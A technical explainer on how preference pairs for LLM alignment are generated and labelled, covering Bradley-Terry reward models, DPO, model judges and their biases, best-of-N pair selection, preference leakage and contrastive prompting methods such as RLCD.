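# Generating preference data with pretrained language models for LLM alignment

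## Preference pairs and the work a generator does

A language model acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This training makes it fluent and teaches it many facts, but gives it no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully, truthfully or safely. Developers therefore train it further to behave as they and its users want, and this is called alignment. One of the main kinds of data used for alignment is preference data, which consists of preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which is labelled as better. The better one is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response.

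For example, a preference pair might have the prompt "Why does ice float on water?" The chosen response is "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. As water freezes, hydrogen bonds hold its molecules in an open lattice, so the same mass fills about 9% more space." The rejected response is "Ice floats because it is cold, and cold things rise."

People used to label such pairs. Language models now write most of the responses and assign many of the labels, which makes pairs cheap and gives dataset makers a lot of control over how they are produced. It is harder to control what a model learns from them. The chosen answer about ice is correct, but it is also three times as long as the other, contains a number, and uses technical vocabulary, and nothing in the pair indicates that correctness is the difference that matters.

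### Why developers collect comparisons

Developers also write ideal answers and train the model to imitate them. This is called supervised fine-tuning, and it usually comes before training on preference data. But good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is no single correct response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to compose an ideal one. No one can write down a formula for what people want from an answer either, and Lambert's textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference data as the proxy for that missing formula.

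Labellers could also score each response out of ten, but they would need to use the scale consistently over time and agree on what each score means. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found them easier to give in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for training.

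However, a comparison carries little information. It records which response was preferred, but not by how much or whether that response was any good. If both answers about ice are wrong, one of them still becomes the chosen response.

### From pairs to a score

The usual way to turn pairs into a training signal is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a labeller preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. With $y_c$ for the chosen and $y_r$ for the rejected response:

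$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues note that Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

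A reward model is a model that learns these scores from preference pairs. Its builders generally take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the parameters to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over the dataset:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

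If the reward model scores the correct answer about ice one point above the wrong one, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.31 if the wrong answer leads by a point. If the correct answer leads by three points, the loss is only 0.05, and widening the lead can barely reduce it. The reward model therefore learns mostly from pairs it still gets wrong or barely gets right.

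Once developers have a reward model, they use it to train the policy, which is the language model they want to align. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the responses that scored well. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text that the reward model scores reliably.

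Real judgments need not fit the assumption of a hidden score. Giving each response a single number rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The model also implies that mistakes die out as the gap between scores widens, whereas people keep making them at a fairly constant rate. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a labeller answers at random. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the data do not fit the model, training still finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the preferences in the data, with most weight on the most frequent comparisons.

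### Training the policy directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the same goal that reinforcement learning pursues here, a high reward with little drift from a fixed reference model. The best policy for that goal has a known form. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then divides by a factor $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to one. Write $\rho(x,y)$ for the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is the best policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. Solving for the reward then gives:

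$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. It depends only on the prompt, however, and the two responses in a pair share a prompt, so it drops out when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry model yields the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_c) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

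Here $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ is the same ratio for the policy in training, whose current parameters are $\theta$. Its numerator, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, is the policy's probability for the whole response $y$, which is the product of its probabilities for each successive token (a word or piece of a word). Its denominator is the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The implicit reward, $\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y)$, measures how much more probable the response is under the policy than under the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets how much a given change in log probability changes the reward, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

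Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and both responses are 50 tokens long. Training begins with the policy identical to the reference, so every implicit reward is 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. If the policy then raises the probability of each chosen token by about 10% and lowers that of each rejected token by about 10%, the two log-ratios are roughly +5 and −5. The gap in implicit reward is 1 and the loss is 0.31, the same as for the reward model.

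Values of −5 for the chosen response and −15 for the rejected one would give the same loss, though both responses would be less probable than at the start, the rejected one more so. Lambert writes that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in practice, and that nobody knows exactly where the lost probability goes.

### Whatever differs consistently

Both losses depend on the two responses only through a difference. Adding ten points to every score leaves the reward model's loss unchanged, which is why developers have to fix a zero for themselves. The consequence for dataset makers is larger than that. Liu and colleagues show it with a simple reward model that represents a prompt and response as a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, 4,096 of them for the language model LLaMA 7B, and gives each number a weight in a list $\eta$. The gap in score is then

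$$\eta^\top\big[\phi(x,y_c) - \phi(x,y_r)\big]$$

and fitting it is an ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. A feature with the same value in both responses contributes nothing. A feature that tends to be higher in chosen responses earns a positive weight, and the regression contains no term for what the dataset's maker had in mind.

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model gave only the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa in full sentences and warned that its information might be out of date. The labeller preferred GPT-4's answer, which was more accurate but also longer, more formal and more cautious. A reward model trained on this pair could learn to reward any of these properties. Only other pairs, in which the more accurate answer is not the longer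 one, can show whether accuracy or length explains the preference. A spurious feature is a property, such as length or formatting, that measurably predicts the label but is not what the dataset is meant to teach.

Human labels don't prevent a bias towards length. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, keeping only posts whose original summaries had 24 to 48 tokens to limit the effect of length. The model still learned to write longer summaries. After controlling for length, its summaries were preferred to the human-written ones around 65% of the time, about 5 points lower than without the control.

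Pairs from two separate generators make the point exactly. Pukdee and colleagues show that if a "good" generator writes the chosen responses and a "bad" one independently writes the rejected responses, the score that training recovers is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the good and the bad generator give to the response. The score is therefore a measure of how typical a text is of one generator as against the other. Imagine two generators that differ in a single habit: the good one opens 20% of its answers with "Great question!" and the bad one 10%. A perfectly trained reward model would then give an answer with that opening a 69% chance of beating the same answer without it.

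### Three jobs in making a dataset

Somebody or something has to supply the prompts, write the responses and settle the labels. Datasets differ mainly in who does which.

| Kind of data | Prompts | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled | Users or hired labellers | Mostly language models | People |
| Judge-labelled | Existing collections or a language model | One or more generators | A judge |
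| Constructed | Existing collections or a language model | Generators working under two different conditions | The condition behind each response |
| Perturbed | The prompts of existing responses | An existing response and an altered copy of it | The direction of the change |

In this table, a generator is an already trained language model that writes responses for a preference dataset. A judge is a language model or reward model that decides which of several responses is better. Constructed data needs no judge because it has a label by construction, meaning that how the two responses were produced determines which is labeled better. Lambert gives the example of the open models SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3, whose developers took chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and rejected responses from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. Perturbed data starts from an existing response,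 called the anchor response, and applies a specified change to it or to a model's internal representation of it. Most perturbations make the anchor worse, so the anchor is the chosen response. If the change is a correction, the corrected response is chosen and the anchor is rejected.

The name "human preference data" is slightly misleading, because machines write most of the responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Labellers wrote the earliest prompts, and later ones came from customers. For the comparison data, OpenAI's own fine-tuned models wrote the responses and labellers ranked them.

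A pretrained generator can be anything from a raw model to an instruction-tuned one. A raw model has been trained only to predict the next word, so it continues whatever text it receives and may follow a question with more questions like it. An instruction-tuned model answers the question directly. The generator can be larger or smaller than the policy, or it can be the policy itself. Responses from the policy are on-policy, and responses from any other model are off-policy.

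That difference matters because DPO adjusts the probabilities of the texts in the dataset. If the policy would rarely write those texts, changing their probability may have little effect on what it does write. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that the responses came from the reference model. For datasets from elsewhere, they recommended first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch. On-policy data also becomes outdated, since each update moves the policy away from the version that wrote it. How much this matters is disputed. According to Lambert, the team behind Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, found that some responses should come from the policy, whereas the Qwen pairs used for SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3 are based on the idea that the contrast within a pair matters more than which model wrote the responses.

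These methods can usefully be divided into those that write two responses freely and those that derive one response from the other. Both kinds can use a language model. A short program can swap a number in an answer, but researchers usually ask a language model to insert a plausible false explanation or make a polite answer curt.

The two answers about ice at the start are of the free kind, and they differ in nearly everything. One can instead derive the rejected response by taking the correct answer as the anchor and changing "9% more space" to "9% less space". The two responses then match in length, tone, vocabulary and layout. Up to the changed word they are identical, so the probabilities of those tokens cancel from the DPO loss, and the training signal comes from "more" against "less" and the few tokens that follow. However, the altered answer also contradicts its own first sentence,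 so a reward model could learn to penalise contradictions without learning anything about ice.

### From human comparisons to model-made pairs

The method began with video. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The average comparison took three to five seconds, and labels on less than 1% of the system's interactions were enough to train it. Text takes longer to judge. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries, which came from the policy they were training, earlier models, and the people who wrote the posts. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used some 33,000 prompts. To speed up the work, they had contractors rank four to nine responses at once, since ranking four yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36.

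Labellers preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the labels were noisy, even though the labellers had been screened and trained. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the researchers on the summarisation project agreed among themselves 73% of the time.

Cost gave developers the strongest reason to look for alternatives to human labelling. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put a human label at $0.67 and a language model's label at $0.06, excluding the costs of training annotators and setting up the model. At those prices, labelling a dataset the size of the summarisation one costs about $43,000 with people and $3,900 with a model. Speed also mattered, because a team that gets its labels in hours can run many more experiments than one that waits weeks. A model also applies the same instructions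 to every pair without tiring, though it can repeat the same mistake across the dataset.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI used a model's judgments in place of human harmlessness labels as early as 2022, but Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that synthetic data became workable for this stage of training only when models of GPT-4's class arrived. Most of the popular DPO datasets now come from models, but synthetic data has not fully replaced human data. Academic studies find that the two perform about equally well, yet according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the leading laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

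## Sampling responses and having a model judge them

Developers build most judge-labelled datasets the same way. They collect prompts, sample several responses to each from one or more generators, have a judge score or compare the responses, and keep two as a preference pair.

Take the question about ice again. A generator picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so four runs on the same prompt usually give four different answers. Suppose a judge scores them out of ten:

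| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| "Ice is less dense than liquid water, because water expands by about 9% when it freezes." | 9 |
| Four paragraphs with headings, which explain the density correctly and then add that trapped air does most of the work | 8 |
| "Because it is lighter than water." | 5 |
| "Ice floats because it is cold, and cold things rise." | 2 |

The usual choice is to pair the highest-ranked answer with the lowest-ranked, which here adds an example to the dataset of a correct explanation being preferred to a false one. If the judge had given slightly more credit for headings, the long answer would have ranked first, and the same procedure would have rewarded a false claim about trapped air.

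### What the prompts cover

Developers often reuse prompts from existing collections and so inherit their mix of subjects. Asking a language model to invent prompts doesn't help much on its own, because it tends to return to the same few topics. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) set the mix in advance with a taxonomy. They wanted Chinese data, so they took 724 subjects from China's official catalogue of undergraduate degrees. For each subject, GPT-4 listed types of question, made the descriptions of those types more realistic, and wrote prompts to match. It also checked for prompts that lacked necessary material, such as a request to summarise an article that isn't included, and for tasks a language model can't do.

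This gave 27,715 prompts. DeepSeek-V2 generated 50,929 from the same catalogue. The two sets were spread over the twelve main disciplines in almost the same proportions because the catalogue determined the coverage, regardless of the model.

It is less clear whether the coverage makes a better policy. Jin and colleagues trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, each from two starting points, and compared their data with two existing Chinese preference datasets. They tested the models on AlignBench, a set of Chinese questions that a judge marks out of ten. With GPT-4o as the judge, the models trained on their data scored highest in all ten comparisons. But their dataset has about 262,000 pairs and the other two have about 17,000 and 11,000, so the taxonomy is only one of several possible explanations.

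A written specification gives tighter control because it also sets out what a good answer looks like. *Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. It samples groups of 8 to 13 rules, ranks the rules in each group to resolve conflicts, and treats each group as a small specification. For a rule that content must be suitable for children, the starting prompt might come from a teacher who wants a story about a magical forest. One language model plans how to provoke a violation, a second writes the user's request, a third answers, and a judge checks the answer against the rules. An answer that breaks a rule becomes the rejected response. The policy is then shown the rules and writes the chosen response. If no answer breaks a rule within five turns, the attempt yields no pair.

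Here, the judge checks only the rejected response. The chosen response is assumed to comply because of the instructions used to generate it.

Ten of these small specifications yielded 277 to 720 pairs each, at about four cents a pair. Wang and colleagues trained models on these pairs and some ordinary instruction data. Average compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3 8B, and from 0.83 to 0.92 for gpt-oss-20b. Compliance improved in all thirty combinations of model and specification, by 0.02 to 0.23. The models also refused fewer harmless requests than before, so the gains did not come simply from refusing more. These are good results for a few hundred pairs, though GPT-4o-mini did the grading.

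### Who writes the responses

Sampling from the policy gives DPO texts that the policy would produce. The rejected response contains one of the policy's own mistakes, and training makes that mistake less likely. The two responses also tend to share a style, which leaves fewer accidental differences between them. However, the chosen response can't be better than the best one the policy samples. If the policy gets the ice question wrong every time, the judge can only choose among wrong answers.

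A pool of models gives a wider range of responses than the policy alone, including some that the policy could never have written. Jin and colleagues used 65 models, from 0.5 to 236 billion parameters. Sixty-five responses make 2,080 possible pairs, too many to judge for every prompt, so they converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then sorted the embeddings into five clusters and kept one response from each, which left ten pairs per prompt. The five always included GPT-4's response, to ensure at least one good answer.

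Models in a pool differ in habits as well as in quality. If GPT-4's answers usually win, then everything that distinguishes GPT-4's prose predicts the label. This is the same problem as in the "Great question!" example, but with 65 generators instead of two.

A stronger generator isn't always more useful. When Wang and colleagues compared models for generating responses, GPT-5.2 broke the rules so rarely that it supplied few rejected responses. They chose a GLM model, which broke the rules more often and whose violations were worded more like the compliant responses.

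To keep its data on-policy, *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws five responses per prompt from the current policy, trains on the best and worst, then samples again from the new policy.

### Taking the best and the worst

Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one makes the gap between them as wide as the samples allow. Suppose the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of $n$ samples is then

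$$E[\text{gap}_n] = s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Big[1-\Phi(z)^n-\big(1-\Phi(z)\big)^n\Big]\,dz$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a single sample scores less than $z$ standard deviations above the mean. The expression in brackets is the probability that $z$ falls somewhere between the lowest and the highest sample. The gap comes to 1.13 standard deviations with two samples, 2.06 with four and 2.85 with eight. After that it grows slowly, and 200 samples give only 5.49.

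If one standard deviation equals one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, a labeller would confirm the order of two responses 76% of the time when they are 1.13 points apart and 95% of the time when they are 2.85 points apart. Sampling more responses therefore looks like an easy way to get cleaner labels.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether sampling more responses per prompt helps. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt from four small models, scored them with a reward model, and trained each model with DPO on its own highest- and lowest-scoring responses. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed reference model. Performance did not improve steadily with more samples. The results for one version of Llama 3 8B fluctuated, and those for its instruction-tuned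 version got worse.

To find out why, Xiao and colleagues took 200 samples per prompt and varied which two formed the preference pair. The scores roughly followed a normal distribution, so they could pick responses by their distance from the mean. The table gives length-corrected win rates in percent when the chosen response is always the highest-scoring of the 200. "Base" marks raw models that they first fine-tuned on conversations.

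| Position of the rejected response | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| 1 below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| At the mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| 1 above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| 2 above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

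For every model, rejecting a response two standard deviations below the mean score works better than rejecting the lowest-scoring one, by between 0.7 and 5 points. Rejecting a response nearly as good as the chosen one works worst. Between these extremes, the rejected response's exact score makes little difference for the base Llama, which stays between 17.6% and 19.1%, but the instruction-tuned Mistral falls steadily from 34.2% to 23.3% as that score rises.

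Pairing the best response with the worst also gave the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting. One plausible reason is that the worst of 200 responses is often bad in an obvious and unusual way, so the policy learns to avoid something it almost never does.

To fix this, they use the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of only five as the rejected one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for a score two standard deviations below the mean. For normally distributed scores, it is on average about 1.16 standard deviations below, but the results in the table suggest that this is close enough. With this rule, performance mostly kept rising up to 200 samples.

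The gain is small for the extra computation. At 400 samples per prompt, the instruction-tuned Llama reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% under the ordinary rule. But earlier researchers had reported 48.2% with the ordinary rule and only five samples, so a developer who stops at five loses about one percentage point.

### From written principles to self-judging

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) based its harmlessness labels on 16 short principles in plain English. First a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers, and Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model then wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful output. A judge model received each pair as a multiple-choice question, together with one principle drawn at random. Under one principle, the judge had to choose the response that was less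 harmful and closer to what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. Bai and colleagues then trained a reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

They kept the judge's probabilities as well as its choices. If the judge gives the first response a probability $q$ of being better, and $\Delta$ is the reward model's score for the first response minus its score for the second, the loss becomes

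$$L_{\text{soft}} = -q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss is smallest when the gap is $\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. With a hard label, where $q$ is 1, widening the gap always lowers the loss further. When $q$ is 0.6, the best gap is about 0.41, and a wider one raises the loss.

Soft labels worked much better than hard ones when the judge answered immediately. When it reasoned step by step first, it usually gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. In that case, Bai and colleagues limited the labels to between 40% and 60%, because without the limit the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

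Crowdworkers rated the resulting policy more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm, with only a small loss in helpfulness. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the model-written labels, because these raters were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question, whereas the earlier human labelers had often preferred answers that dodged.

Too much training also made the model give stock reassurances that the user was valued and cared for. Bai and colleagues reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. The main attraction of written principles is that a developer who dislikes what the labels reward can edit a sentence and run the judge again, without hiring anyone. The drawback is that a short principle leaves most of the interpretation to the judge.

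Google researchers then compared human and model labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. A large version of the language model PaLM 2 labelled existing pairs of responses, and the researchers used the labels to train a much smaller version. Human evaluators preferred this policy's summaries to those of a supervised baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. The two policies tied when evaluators compared their summaries directly. In harmless dialogue, 88% of responses from the policy trained on model labels were rated harmless, compared with 76% from the policy trained on human labels.

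*UltraFeedback* (2023) collected responses from many models to about 64,000 prompts and had GPT-4 rate them in more detail, with separate scores for different aspects of quality. A reward model trained only on these ratings averaged 66.8% accuracy on four sets of human preferences, over six points better than earlier open reward models. Mixing in other open datasets added three to four points. The prompts became a standard resource, and Xiao and colleagues used them for their sampling experiments.

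Separate scores need a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes how to grade each one. In *BridgeAlign*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) had experts write twelve criteria for texts in the humanities and social sciences, then checked the model judges against 20 human annotators on more than 400 documents. GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority of the annotators 91% of the time, and a smaller Qwen model 86%.

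A judge model with a rubric can score responses one at a time or in pairs. Jin and colleagues found that judge models often gave similar responses identical scores when they saw only one at a time, so they showed two together and asked for scores on relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness.

Two papers from 2024 reduced the need for outside feedback. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues) used a reward model to score many samples from the policy, then added the best and worst to the reward model's own training data. This helped about as much as adding a similar quantity of new human comparisons. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues) used one model to both generate and judge responses. Llama 2 70B answered prompts, scored its own answers out of five, and trained with DPO on the best and worst. The improved model then repeated the process. Two rounds raised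 its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.9% to 20.4%.

A model that gives the wrong explanation for floating ice will probably also give that explanation a high score when it judges its own answers. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to judges that share weights with the policy, and argue that self-judging amplifies the policy's existing biases. Self-judging can still work at first. In one of the Google experiments, a model improved when its starting version scored its answers during reinforcement learning, with no preference pairs. Evaluators preferred the trained model to the starting version 66% of the time.

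Current pipelines still use written criteria, sample multiple responses and usually pair the best with the worst, but many use a separate model as the judge. Zhou and colleagues sample responses from the policy and have GPT-4o judge them, with access to web search and a reward model. Some developers also combine methods, as Olmo 3's developers did by using both judged and constructed pairs. According to Lambert's textbook, the same judging set-up is now also used to produce rubric-based rewards for reinforcement learning on tasks without checkable answers.

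### Random errors and consistent ones

A judge's random mistakes do surprisingly little harm, because mistakes in opposite directions largely cancel over tens of thousands of pairs. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the largest judge agreed with human labels on 78% of summary pairs and the smallest on 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Yet evaluators preferred the policy trained on the smallest judge's labels to the baseline 68% of the time, against 71% for the largest, a difference that was not statistically significant.

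Mistakes in the same direction accumulate, and adding more judges may not help. When Jin and colleagues compared annotators on 300 pairs, three doctoral students agreed with one another 77% to 80% of the time. Six language models agreed with one another 90% to 96% of the time, but with the students only 74% to 90% of the time. The models evidently share tendencies that people don't, and a vote among the models would not remove them.

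Judges often have a consistent bias towards whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second, and smaller judges have it more. This is easy to correct, and the standard method is to ask twice with the order reversed and average the results. Suppose a judge gives the correct answer about ice an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The label is then 70%. A judge that always picks the first response gives 100% and then 0%, which average to an uninformative label of 50%.

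Prompting makes a smaller difference. In the Google experiments, asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing usually raised its agreement with people by one or two percentage points. Adding worked examples to the prompt often lowered agreement, and eight examples cut it from 77% to 70% on summaries.

A judge's preference for longer responses is harder to remove, because swapping the order of the responses doesn't reduce it and pairing the best response with the worst amplifies it. If scores and lengths are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, the chosen response will be longer than the rejected one, on average, by 0.3 times the gap in score, with both measured in standard deviations. This difference is 0.34 standard deviations of length with two samples and 0.85 with eight. Sampling more responses therefore reduces random errors in the labels but increases the difference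 in length.

The policies in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* learned to write longer responses, whether the labels came from people or from a model. They still beat the baseline after the researchers corrected for length. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of policy showed any meaningful improvement after this correction.

Human labels could in principle correct a judge's bias. Liu and colleagues describe the judge as a biased stand-in for human opinion, and point to recent work on combining many model labels with a few careful human ones. The Google researchers tried a simple mixture and found no improvement over human labels alone. The other option is to clean the data after the model has judged it.

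### Judges and their relatives

Judges also tend to overrate text from models like themselves. Peng and colleagues noticed this when a Qwen model scored human-written web documents against its own versions and generally rated its own higher. Noise in the human documents explained part of the gap, and they attributed the rest to the judge's bias toward its own writing.

The effect can also be indirect. If GPT-4o writes the training data for a small model and later judges that model's answers, it may score them higher for habits learned from GPT-4o. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of two pretrained models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. All three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against one another.

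To measure leakage between generators $i$ and $j$, let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate of $i$'s student when $j$ is the judge. The excess credit that $i$ gives its own student is

$$\frac{W_{ii}-m_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

and the leakage score is the average of this figure for the two generators. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own generator and 40% under the other one, the excess is 20%.

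With GPT-4o and Gemini as the two generators, the leakage score averaged 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. For the Llama and Gemini pair, the averages were 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, they were near zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%, so leakage is common but not universal.

The score also falls as the relationship becomes more distant. In the GPT-4o and Gemini experiment with Mistral, replacing each judge with another model from the same series cut the score from 23.6% to 8.9%, and using older models from the same families cut it to 2.8%.

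These students had learned by imitation, which is not how preference data is usually used, so Li and colleagues also tested the procedure in this section. They fine-tuned Mistral on human-written data, sampled two responses per prompt, had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between them, and trained with DPO. The leakage score fell to 5.2%, which makes sense because the judge only chose between two texts and wrote neither. The experiment covered only one pair of judges and one student, but it suggests that a judge's labels carry much less of its style than its responses do. Leakage is probably somewhere in between when the pool includes the judge's own responses.

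The judges could not identify their own students' answers much better than chance, but a small classifier trained to tell the three kinds of student apart was right 82% of the time, so the answers do contain identifying traces. Some of these traces are stylistic. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini models fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Instructing a judge to be fair did not help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples did. On human-labelled comparisons, this adjustment cut the excess of errors in favour of GPT-4's relatives from 17.8 percentage points to 7.3.

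In *TaP*, GPT-4 wrote the prompts, supplied one of the five responses and labelled the pairs, and GPT-4o then scored the trained models. By GPT-4o's scores, models trained on the *TaP* data lead those trained on the better of two rival datasets by an average of 0.29 points out of ten. Jin and colleagues also report scores from DeepSeek-V3, which put the average lead at 0.17, with a rival dataset ahead in two of the ten comparisons. Most of the lead remains under DeepSeek-V3, but the GPT-4o scores alone would overstate it.

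### Labels learned from private preferences

A judge can also learn from human comparisons that must stay private, such as those of a company's customers. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) does this with a method called DPPrefSyn. It relies on differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can change the probability of any result. At a privacy budget of 2, the limit is a factor of about 7.4, plus a tiny allowance. The method sorts the private pairs into five groups with similar preferences and trains a small reward model on each, adding noise to protect individual records. A generator then writes five responses to each public prompt, and one of the reward models picks the best and the worst. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, a model with 2.8 billion parameters trained on these pairs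 won 56.5% of comparisons with the dataset's own preferred responses. Training on the real pairs gave 37.0% with the same privacy protection and 38.7% with none. Most of this advantage comes from the responses, since supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone reached 55.2% and DPO on the pairs added only 1.3 points. The choice of generator can also reverse the result. In a test on a different dataset with Qwen3 4B as the policy, pairs written by Llama 3 8B gave a win rate of 51.7%, below the 54.9% from privately training on the real data, whereas pairs written by a Qwen model gave 86.5%.

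## Fixing the label by how the responses are generated

A dataset maker can also decide the label before generating either response. They generate the two responses under conditions that should differ in quality, such as prompts for a careful and a careless answer or a large and a small model, and label the response from the better condition as chosen. This removes the need for a judge and keeps a judge's preferences out of the labels, but each label is then only a prediction of which response will be better. If a model has learned the myth that trapped air keeps ice afloat, a prompt for a careful answer will produce a long, confident explanation based on that myth, which will still be labeled as chosen.

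### Contrasting prompts

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) used the same model to generate both responses from two different prompts. The models were raw LLaMA models, which were given a written conversation between a person and an assistant to continue. Each prompt included a short description in brackets just before the assistant's reply, which called the reply harmless in one prompt and harmful in the other. The response to the prompt that said harmless became the chosen response.

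For the question about ice, the descriptions might be "helpful" and "unhelpful". The positive prompt might produce "Ice is less dense than water, because water expands when it freezes", and the negative one "Who cares? It just does." The label is right, but the rejected answer is rude as well as uninformative, so a reward model could learn mostly about rudeness. Yang and colleagues tried to limit such side effects by wording the two prompts as similarly as possible. They also wanted the positive prompt to be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired quality, but they found similarity more worthwhile to work on, because the generator amplifies even a small contrast between the prompts.

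The formula for pairs from two separate generators shows why the wording matters. Here one model under two prompts takes the place of the two generators, so the score that training recovers is

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x,+)}{p(y\mid x,-)}=\log\frac{P(+\mid x,y)}{P(-\mid x,y)}$$

The second step follows from Bayes' rule because each prompt produces half of the responses. A perfectly trained reward model therefore estimates the odds that a response came from the positive prompt. Any trait that the word "unhelpful" makes more common in the generator's responses, including rudeness, lowers the score.

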